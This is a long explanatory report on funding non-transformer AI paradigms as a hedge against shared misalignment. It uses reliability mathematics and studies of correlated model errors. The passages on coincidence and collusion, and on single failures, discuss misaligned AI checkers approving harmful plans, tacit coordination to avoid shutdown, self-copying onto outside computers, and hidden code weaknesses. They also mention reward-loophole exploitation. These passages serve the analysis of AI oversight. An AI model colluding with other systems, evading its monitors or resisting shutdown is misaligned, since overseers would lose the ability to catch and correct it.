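# Funding alternative AI architectures as a hedge against shared failures

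## What it means to fund a different kind of AI as insurance

Most of the leading AI systems are large neural networks that use the same design, the transformer, and are trained in much the same way. Governments and philanthropists also fund research on other kinds of AI, and one reason to do so is insurance. If the common method has a flaw that leads systems to pursue the wrong aims, the flaw could appear in all the leading systems at once, and switching from one company's model to another's would not help. A system built by a different method might not have the flaw.

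The reasoning behind this kind of insurance is older than AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes civilisation's resilience to its variety of peoples and institutions, which seldom all fail together because they fail for unrelated reasons. It compares reliance on a few similar models to reliance on a single crop, which one blight can ruin, and cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. Some researchers go further, arguing that perfect alignment of AI with human wishes is mathematically impossible, so society should want a permanent mix of competing systems that balance and correct one another (King's College London, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, 2026). The insurance argument is more modest, since it is compatible with the possibility that the transformer may turn out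 fine.

Either way, the systems have to differ in the places where flaws arise, and judging that takes some knowledge of how developers build them.

### The transformer and its usual training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Data passes through successive layers of simple processing units, and the weights set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly corrects the network's mistakes by adjusting the weights to improve its performance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The network's internal features come from this process rather than a designer's plan, so a developer can release a network with a flaw that nobody put there.

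A transformer is a neural network that relies on an operation called attention. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention then lets each token use information from the tokens before it. In the sentence "The committee rejected the plan because it cost too much", the network has to link "it" to the plan rather than the committee, and attention lets the network make that link directly.

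In symbols, the network computes a query vector *q* from the current token, and a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ* from each token *i* up to and including the current one. Each value gets a weight proportional to exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the weights are scaled to sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. Because the network compares every token with all the earlier ones, the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length, and much of the research on other architectures began as an attempt to avoid that growth.

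The training recipe is the data, objectives and stages by which developers train a model. The usual recipe starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check of whether the model solved a mathematics problem or wrote a working program. Finally, the developer adds other software around the model, such as filters that block harmful material or tools that let it act on a computer.

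### The layers in which systems can differ

A model's architecture is the structure of its computation, not its data or training. A paradigm is the broader term for a whole way of building AI, including the architecture, the training recipe and the choice of which parts the system learns and which parts people specify by hand. Two systems can differ in several of these design decisions, and we can't infer from a difference in one whether they differ in the others.

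In 2023 two Berkeley researchers, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, set out to copy LLaMA, a language model from Meta. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* followed Meta's architecture, optimiser and learning schedule exactly. The only difference its developers acknowledged was the data set, an open reproduction of Meta's. Across a range of tests, the 7-billion-parameter versions averaged 0.53 for Meta's model and 0.55 for the copy. Similar averages do not prove that the models miss the same questions. Still, nothing in how OpenLLaMA was made gives a reason to expect different flaws, even though the two models would count as separate if funders counted developers.

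The other pair has the opposite pattern. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention in 75% of the layers of Olmo 3, an open transformer from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, with Gated DeltaNet. This component keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text and updates it token by token. They kept the training setup as close to Olmo 3's as they could to make the comparison clean. Much of the later training data was also the same.

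| Layer | What it settles | OpenLLaMA beside LLaMA | Olmo Hybrid beside Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What the model learns from | Open reproduction of Meta's data | Data sets made for Olmo 3 |
| Objective | What pre-training tries to improve | Next-token prediction in both | Next-token prediction in both |
| Optimisation method | How the algorithm adjusts the weights | Same optimiser and schedule | Nearly the same settings |
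| Architecture | The structure of the computation | Same | Attention gone from three-quarters of the network layers |
| Post-training | Which behaviour developers reward afterwards | None in either base model | Part of Olmo 3's pipeline, with nearly the same data |
| Deployment | The software, permissions and users around the model | Downloadable weights, with a freer licence | Downloadable weights in both |

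Commercial models mostly fall somewhere between these pairs. According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Mistral 3 Large, from the French company Mistral, has the same architecture as V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, except for the size and number of some components. Kimi K2, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, is a larger version of the same design that uses a different optimiser. Mistral's model has its own tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), from which Raschka infers that the company probably trained it from scratch. A fault that came from the architecture would affect all three models, even though they have different owners and were trained separately.

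Which layer matters depends on where a flaw comes from. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems often give answers that match a user's stated preferences at the expense of the facts. If this habit comes from human raters, who like agreement, a new architecture trained on the same ratings will probably acquire it too, while an ordinary transformer with a different source of reward might not.

### Misalignment, shared failure and hedge

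An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a model might pass a test by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, and Bengio and colleagues report that such behaviour has become more common. The system need not be malicious or aware of what it is doing. The definition excludes ordinary errors, such as getting a date wrong, and misuse, where a system does what a criminal asks of it.

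A shared failure is one that appears in several systems because of a common cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a small number of similar models, which also overlap in their training data and may learn from text that other models wrote. Shared failures are hard to identify because many systems can fail a hard question without having a defect in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" assumes a baseline for how often independent models would agree, and that the result also depends on which models and questions the researcher picks.

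A hedge is a bet that pays off when the main bet fails. Here the main bet is that developers can make transformer-based systems safe enough to rely on. A hedge doesn't have to outperform transformers in ordinary times, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even though most buyers lose money on it. A different kind of AI could replace the mainstream systems if a newly discovered flaw forced people to withdraw them. It could also act as a check on those systems while they are still running. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives the reason for using a different kind of AI as a check: similar systems can be poor overseers of one another, and a safety design with several lines of defence depends on those lines failing under different conditions.

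### More developers or more paradigms

A government worried about depending on a few AI systems can fund more developers working within the same paradigm, or developers working in other paradigms.

Funding more developers adds owners, security teams and managers. That protects against a bankruptcy, an outage, a foreign supplier cutting off access or a botched training run at one company. It can also address flaws in post-training data and deployment rules, if the new developers choose different ones. A practical advantage is that the method already works. But adding developers doesn't address flaws that come from the transformer or from next-token prediction.

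Funding more paradigms means funding systems that differ in their architecture, their objective, or how much of them people specify by hand. This addresses flaws that every transformer developer would share, which adding more developers cannot do. But it may not reduce concentration, because one large company can own several paradigms, and it costs more per usable system because much of the research will fail.

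*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) partly explains why either would need public money. It describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker, yet produce correlated failures that can leave society worse off than independent, noisier judges would. The paper is about prediction, not misaligned agents, but the same incentive applies to AI customers, who each buy the best model on offer and don't pay for the benefit that others would get from variety.

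One grant can combine both policies. In June 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's public research funder, announced up to £60 million for two laboratories that are meant to explore new architectures and learning methods and also to reduce dependence on a few providers. Its stated reasons were mainly sovereignty, efficiency and openness. They did not include insurance against misalignment, although the head of one laboratory spoke of AI "better aligned with human needs".

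### Four conditions for insurance

A new kind of AI can be scientifically valuable without being useful as insurance. To work as a hedge against shared misalignment, it has to meet four conditions.

1. It fails differently. A new label is weak evidence of this: *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* warns that counts of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini tend to err in the same direction on the same forecasting questions, offers overlapping data, similar training from human feedback and the transformer architecture as possible causes. A funder who pays for a new architecture has bought protection against only the last of these. There is some ground for hope in what *Monoculture Robust Learning* says about earlier research: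 for many tasks, equally accurate models exist that disagree about individual cases. Standard training often fails to find them unless somebody tries.

2. It is capable enough to use. A replacement must do enough of the mainstream system's work that people would accept the switch, while a checker may need much less, if judging an action is easier than choosing one. The bar is high in the first case. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and UKRI's £60 million, split between two laboratories, falls well short of that. The bar also moves, because the frontier (the most capable systems at a given time) keeps advancing while the alternative is in development.

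3. It stays distinct. Success works against this condition, since mainstream developers adopt what performs well. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes Moonshot AI's K3, at that time by far the largest model with downloadable weights, as essentially a scaled-up version of an earlier model that mixed attention with a cheaper alternative. An alternative can also drift towards the mainstream through its data. For one part of Olmo Hybrid's post-training, Merrill and colleagues used reasoning examples that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had generated. A system that learns from a transformer's answers may learn its faults along with them, whatever its own architecture.

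4. It costs less risk than it saves. Research that somebody funds for safety can make AI more capable in general, an effect known as spillover. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, after 49% fewer training tokens, and a saving of that kind is open to every developer, careful or not. Some invented numbers give the scale of the problem. Say the main paradigm has a 20% chance of failing badly, and a funding programme has a one-in-ten chance of producing a backup that would avert the harm. The programme then cuts the chance of harm from 20% to 18%. If spillover raised the main paradigm's own chance of failure from 20% to a little over 22%, by leaving less time for safety work, the whole benefit would be gone.

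## How different systems lower the chance of failing together

A backup is useful only if it works when the main system has failed, and a checker only if it catches what the main system gets wrong. The value of either depends on how often it fails together with the main system. Researchers on safety-critical software for aircraft and nuclear reactors had the same problem and worked out much of the mathematics in the 1980s.

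### The chance that both fail

Suppose that one system fails with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability *p*₁ · *p*₂. To allow for dependence, let *A* equal 1 when the first system fails and 0 when it works, and define *B* in the same way for the second system. The product *AB* equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability of a joint failure. The covariance of *A* and *B* is the average of *AB* minus the average of *A* times the average of *B*. Rearranging that definition gives

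P(both fail) = *p*₁ · *p*₂ + cov(*A*, *B*),

a formula that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, apply to pairs of programs. To get the error correlation *ρ*, divide the covariance by the standard deviations of *A* and *B*. Since *A* is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so its variance is *p*₁ − *p*₁², or *p*₁(1 − *p*₁). The same goes for *B*, and substitution gives

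P(both fail) = *p*₁ · *p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In this example, where all inputs are illustrative, two similar AI systems each fail on 10% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.6. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, compared with 0.01 if their failures were independent, so most of the joint failures come from the correlation. When the first system fails, the second also fails 64% of the time.

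The second system could be replaced with one that works differently. The new system fails on 20% of cases, but its error correlation with the first system is only 0.2. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.044. The new pair has nearly a third fewer joint failures, even though the new system fails twice as often as the one it replaced.

This advantage disappears if the new system's failure rate stays at 20% but the correlation rises above about 0.37, or if the correlation stays at 0.2 but the failure rate rises above about 35%. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a manager who knows the best method for writing a certain program and needs a second version. Using a very different but much less reliable method for the second version can produce a worse pair than using the best method twice. But two inferior methods can make the best pair if they are different enough.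 For instance, two independent systems that each fail on 20% of cases would fail together on only 4%, less often than either pair above. So a funder can't judge a new system's worth as a backup from its failure rate alone.

### When one failure is enough

Sometimes harm follows if any of the systems fails. If two systems fail at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance of at least one failure is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − P(both fail), because adding the two rates counts joint failures twice.

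| Illustrative figures | Two similar systems | One similar system replaced by a dissimilar one |
|---|---|---|
| First system fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second system fails | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error correlation | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both fail | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| At least one fails | 0.136 | 0.256 |

The dissimilar system's lower reliability explains most of the rise in the chance of at least one failure, from 0.136 to 0.256. If that system failed on only 10% of cases, the chance of a joint failure would be 0.028 and the chance of at least one failure would be 0.172, still higher than for the similar pair. The two probabilities always add up to *p*₁ + *p*₂, so if the failure rates stay fixed, any fall in the chance of a joint failure raises the chance of at least one failure by the same amount. Diversity spreads the same failures over more cases, which helps where harm requires all the systems to fail and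 hurts where one failure is enough.

When AI systems oversee one another, harm occurs only if they all fail. If an AI agent writes a hidden weakness into a company's software, the weakness causes harm only if the AI that reviews the code misses it. The standard example in Littlewood and colleagues is similar, with a reactor that has two separate protection channels, either of which can shut it down. Replacement also works this way, since people lose the service only if the backup shares the flaw of the systems they withdrew.

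A single failure may be enough to cause loss of control. A misaligned system that copied itself onto outside computers, or sabotaged a power grid, could do great harm even if every other system behaved well. Each new kind of system with the ability and access to do such things adds another way they could happen.

The danger from a new system's own flaws therefore depends heavily on how people use it. A backup in storage adds almost no danger until somebody switches it on. A checker that can only block actions will sometimes block harmless ones, which is expensive but seldom disastrous. But a system that competes in the market, with the same permissions as the mainstream ones, exposes society to its flaws from the first day. Where both single and double failures are possible, the example gives a rough way to weigh them. Swapping in the dissimilar system lowers the chance of a double failure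 by 0.020 and raises the chance of at least one failure by 0.120, so the swap is worth making only if the extra harm from a double failure is more than six times the harm from a single one.

Majority voting is harder to classify, because only a majority of the systems has to fail to cause harm. Suppose three systems vote. If they are identical and each fails on 10% of cases, the majority is wrong on 10% of cases. Three different systems could do worse. If each pair fails together on its own separate 5% of cases, every system still fails on 10%, but the majority is wrong on 15%. Littlewood and colleagues report that diversity can make a voting system worse even when all the methods are equally reliable.

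### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written by teams who never spoke to each other don't necessarily fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Early advocates of running several programs side by side had tended to assume that such programs would fail independently.

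Imagine all the programs that people might write to meet a given specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Building two programs separately amounts to picking two at random from this population. On any particular input their failures are independent, and both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over the inputs gives a single program's chance of failure, E[*θ*], and the chance that two programs both fail, which is

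E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So separately built programs will almost always fail together more often than independence implies, even if the teams had no contact. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

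*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model for hardware, using two emergency cooling pumps of the same type. If one pump doesn't start, conditions are probably bad for all pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. If each pump fails 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1% when conditions make no difference, and 10% when every pump fails under certain conditions and none fails otherwise.

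The two similar AI systems fall between these extremes, with a 0.064 chance of failing together. A shared pool of hard inputs is enough to produce this figure and the correlation of 0.6. For example, about 15.6% of inputs could be hard, with each system failing independently on 64% of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each system would then fail on 10% of all inputs (0.156 × 0.64), and both would fail on 6.4% (0.156 × 0.64²).

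Funding another developer within the same paradigm is roughly like drawing another program from the same population. It may help, but less than it would if failures were independent. For one hypothetical population, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that bringing the failure rate below one in a billion by majority vote would take seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent. Adding voters can even raise the failure rate. If three of the similar AI systems voted, the majority would be wrong on 11% of inputs, against 10% for a single system, because on a hard input each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. With a very large number of voters, the figure would approach 15.6%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 that programs written by people failed together more often than chance would predict, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus,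 2026) reports the same for programs written by AI.

Applying the model to misalignment takes some care. A program runs on many inputs, so researchers can in principle count its failures. But a whole paradigm either has a hidden flaw or doesn't, and the pumps are a better analogy for that. The "conditions" are then facts that nobody yet knows, such as whether a certain kind of reinforcement learning tends to produce unwanted aims in very capable systems. If it does, every system trained that way is at risk, whichever company made it. Nobody can measure the correlation for a one-off event like this, so any figure is a judgement about how much two paradigms have in common.

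### Using different methods on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams whose managers make them work differently, for example by assigning different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty function, *θ*ᴬ for method A and *θ*ᴮ for method B. If a manager picks one program from each method, the chance that both fail is

E[*θ*ᴬ · *θ*ᴮ] = E[*θ*ᴬ] · E[*θ*ᴮ] + cov(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ).

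A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the AI example, the dissimilar system and the first one fail together on 4.4% of inputs. If the pool of hard inputs is the same as before, the dissimilar system fails on 44% of the inputs that are hard for the first system and on about 16% of the rest. It has its own weak points but also shares many of the first system's. For joint failures to be less likely than if the two systems failed independently, the dissimilar system would have to fail on those hard inputs less often than its overall rate of 20%. If it failed on only 10% of them, the chance of a joint failure would be 1%, half of what independence gives.

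Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming such a favourable pattern in a real project. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the later review calls that case contrived. A weaker but more useful result is that if pairs built entirely by either method would be equally reliable, a mixed pair is at least as reliable on average, even when the methods find mostly the same inputs hard. For systems that need only one working program, the best plan is to use all the methods and spread the programs over them as evenly as possible. With five programs and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. For AI, that favours funding a second paradigm before funding another developer in the first. But the result assumes that the methods are equally good, and an immature paradigm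 probably won't be as good as an established one.

These results are averages over the programs that people might have written, so they may not hold for a particular pair. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable while possibly making the programs less diverse. If developers in two AI paradigms used the same safety tests to fix their systems, they might remove the failures that differ and leave the shared ones that the tests miss. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

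The chance of failing together also depends on the inputs. If someone deliberately chose the hard inputs in the AI example, the similar pair would fail together 41% of the time and the dissimilar pair 28% of the time, compared with 6.4% and 4.4% in ordinary use. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture the dependence between programs, and their doubt is more serious when an attacker can search for weak points.

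### Coincidence and collusion

In all these models the systems fail together by coincidence, without responding to each other. Misaligned AI systems might also coordinate. A checker could recognise a harmful plan and approve it anyway because it would serve the checker's own aims. Measuring each system's errors separately would not reveal this danger, since two systems could have a low error correlation on ordinary tests and still cooperate when they had a reason to.

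In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that designers can prevent superintelligent systems from colluding against people. He was answering the common assumption that such systems would unite, which would make it pointless to use one to check another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts that part of the report and adds comments from 2025, he writes that collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can see what the others do. It is also easier when the plan can survive a defector and when all the participants know that these conditions hold.

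Designers can make AI systems less likely to fail together by using many different systems, giving some of them the job of finding faults in the others' answers, and limiting the channels between them. They can also use fixed models that keep no memory from one question to the next. A single critic that refuses to go along with a false answer could then expose it. Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to do much of this, since competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. He has also said that the argument does not depend on any limit to the systems' intelligence.

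The weakest premise is that unlike systems will have trouble finding a reason to cooperate. Systems with different aims can still both gain from cooperating. Suppose two systems have unrelated aims, and neither will achieve anything if people switch it off. If they worked together to prevent that and then drew lots for control, each would have an even chance of achieving its aim. They would have no reason to cooperate only if their aims were exactly opposed, so that any gain for one was a loss for the other. Designers can give a critic an opposing task and reward it for every fault it finds, but they can't be sure the trained critic will pursue that task, because ensuring that it does is the alignment problem again.

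Diversity gives better protection against tacit coordination. Two copies of a model can act together without exchanging a message, since each is likely to reach the same decision as the other. Systems that differ would need to communicate, or to predict each other well enough that each could cooperate only if the other would. More capable systems might be able to do that even if they were built on different paradigms, and the arguments on both sides remain informal.

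The idea that one honest critic can ruin a conspiracy also depends on whether the people in charge can tell a true accusation from a false one, which becomes harder as the plans under review become more complicated. It applies more to deception, where every critic has to stay silent, than to an attack that two systems could carry out while the rest did nothing.

The simplest use of an alternative AI is as the only checker for one mainstream system. This involves only two participants, so it lacks Drexler's advantage of large numbers. If the two work together on the same files for days, they can also communicate and observe each other's actions. The difference in paradigm would then have to provide most of the protection against failing together. But Drexler's examples of diversity are different histories and adversarial objectives, and a new architecture provides neither. A new kind of network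 trained on the mainstream system's data and rewards would have much the same history as that system. Two transformers with separate data and opposing tasks might come closer to what he had in mind.

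## Do models from different developers fail in the same way?

The insurance value of adding developers depends on how much less often two models fail together when they come from different companies rather than the same one. Researchers have measured this for exam questions, programs and forecasts, but there is no comparable measurement for misalignment.

### Wrong answers in common

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, taken from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would have matched about 13% of the time, since most questions had ten options, and all 60,726 pairs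 of models matched more often than that. On a second leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, which has four options per question and includes commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

This measure depends on which answers two models give when both are wrong, whereas the error correlation in the formula for joint failures depends on whether they fail on the same questions. The chance figure is also easy to exceed, because exam writers include tempting wrong options, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative than the gap between 42% and 13%.

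Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much more often two models give the same wrong answer when they share a company or an architecture. On the Hugging Face questions, an otherwise average pair that shares neither has a predicted agreement of 0.398. Sharing a company adds 0.066 and sharing an architecture adds 0.076, so a pair that shares both would agree on about 54% of the questions both get wrong. Changing both therefore removes about a third of the agreement above chance. The same-company effect was smaller elsewhere. It was 0.022 on Helm, and 0.021 and not statistically significant when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions.

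Here, "architecture" means the label for a model's class in Hugging Face's software. Nearly all the labels in the appendix are varieties of transformer, such as Llama, Qwen2, Mistral and Gemma 2. The one clear exception is Falcon3-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which keeps a fixed-size running state instead of attending to all earlier text. It appears in only 348 of the 60,726 pairs, too few for the regression to show what would happen if developers abandoned the transformer. The label is also unreliable for distinguishing between transformers. For example, one Qwen model counts as a Llama because somebody converted it to Llama's format. Many models with the same label are modified versions of one original and share much of its training, so the 0.076 probably reflects shared training as well as shared structure.

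On Helm, accuracy mattered more than shared ownership for how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement rises by about 0.135, six times the effect of sharing a company. On the Hugging Face questions, the rise is 0.05. This is a problem for a government that wants several excellent models from different suppliers, since those are the models whose wrong answers match most often. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

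Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the fact that two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Let *c*_obs be the probability that two models choose the same option, and let *c*_exp be the probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. The similarity is then

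*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

which is zero for models that agree no more than independent ones would.

They also asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The models gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%. This bias extended to similar models from other companies, so a developer that used a competitor's model as a checker might still get inflated marks.

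### Another model or another company

Several studies from 2026 help to distinguish between adding a second model from the same developer and adding one from a different developer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, compared 15 recent models from nine providers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models judging which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities.

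| Error correlation | Repeated answers from one model | Models from one developer or family | Models from different developers or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed tests | Not given | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | Not given | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, general judging | Not given | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 (frontier models) |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, Fermi problems | 0.91 | No clear difference from other models | 0.59 (all pairs of different models) |

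On the Fermi problems, switching to a different model made a large difference, but choosing one from a different family added little or nothing. Chen's figures for the mixed tests are the most favourable to funding more developers. If two systems each fail on 10% of cases, both fail on 5.8% of cases when the correlation between their failures is 0.53, on 5.1% when it is 0.46, and on 1% when their failures are independent.

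Adding more models with correlated errors soon helps very little. When *n* judges have an average error correlation *ρ*, averaging their judgements is about as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The six frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average correlation of 0.44, so they were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Any number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.3.

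The failures of frontier judges were far less correlated with those of judges based on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The average correlation between the two groups was 0.07. This low figure may be partly arithmetic, because two judges with very different failure rates can't have a correlation close to one. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but it suggests that a difference in capability can make judges' failures more varied than a difference in developer does. Similarly, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared no fewer errors with a Qwen judge than the Qwen auditors did. The most helpful auditor was a smaller Qwen model, whose errors overlapped least with the judge's. That comparison included only six arrangements.

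Pairwise correlations can also mislead, because they don't determine how often a whole group fails together, as Chen proves. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and no two of them are correlated. If all three are independent, they fail together one time in eight. But if either exactly one system or all three fail on every case, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, each pair is still uncorrelated and all three fail together one time in four.

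Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Some of those problems may also have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong. Still, a government that wants insurance cares most about cases where every available system fails, and pairwise correlations may understate how often that happens.

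Sometimes at least one model has the right answer, but users can't tell which one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

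### Programs written by people and by agents

Researchers can test for shared failures more rigorously in programs, because they can run a program on a million inputs and find the line of code that caused a failure. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that would decide from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of a million random cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake in geometry.

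Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the main trial, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

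Using a different agent system reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs where both programs had failures, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems.

Voting still worked well on average. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible trio of the 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very unreliable program, which had failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. About 68% of the trios never failed. The rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, close to the 419 failures of the worst trios. Voting had removed the faults unique to one program but left the shared faults that a hedge is supposed to protect against.

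The previous study used a single, well-known specification, so its figures may not apply to other tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. It compares the improvement in reliability from a real majority vote with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The real vote achieved 0.43 of the expected improvement with three programs and 0.44 with five. Voting with five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct program from 0.88 to 0.91.

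Mixing models was the most effective change. Three programs from one model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, while mixed sets achieved 0.44. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. But the best mixed pair, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, using only OpenAI's Codex would also have been the most reliable choice, because none of its accepted programs failed.

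Variety can still be useful. Researchers picked the best model after seeing the results, but a funder doesn't know in advance which model will have a hidden flaw. Diversifying makes sense for a funder who can't identify the best model, even if that model would have outperformed the mixture.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, so greater capability doesn't make errors more alike on every kind of task. This seems to contradict Kim and Goel, probably because the tasks differ. In programming, weaker models tend to make the same simple mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and stronger models avoid them. On a multiple-choice exam, the questions stronger models still miss may be the ones with the most tempting wrong options. The twelve models also excluded the largest frontier systems.

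Their inspection of about 650 faulty programs shows that two systems can fail on different tests for the same reason, so relying on measured diversity can be misleading. For one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying fault. They looked at overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

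### Forecasts and their common sources

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro's probability estimates for 568 events. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might differ.

The correlation of 0.77 partly reflects how unpredictable the events were. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would be perfectly correlated, even if they had reached that answer for unrelated reasons. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common flaw.

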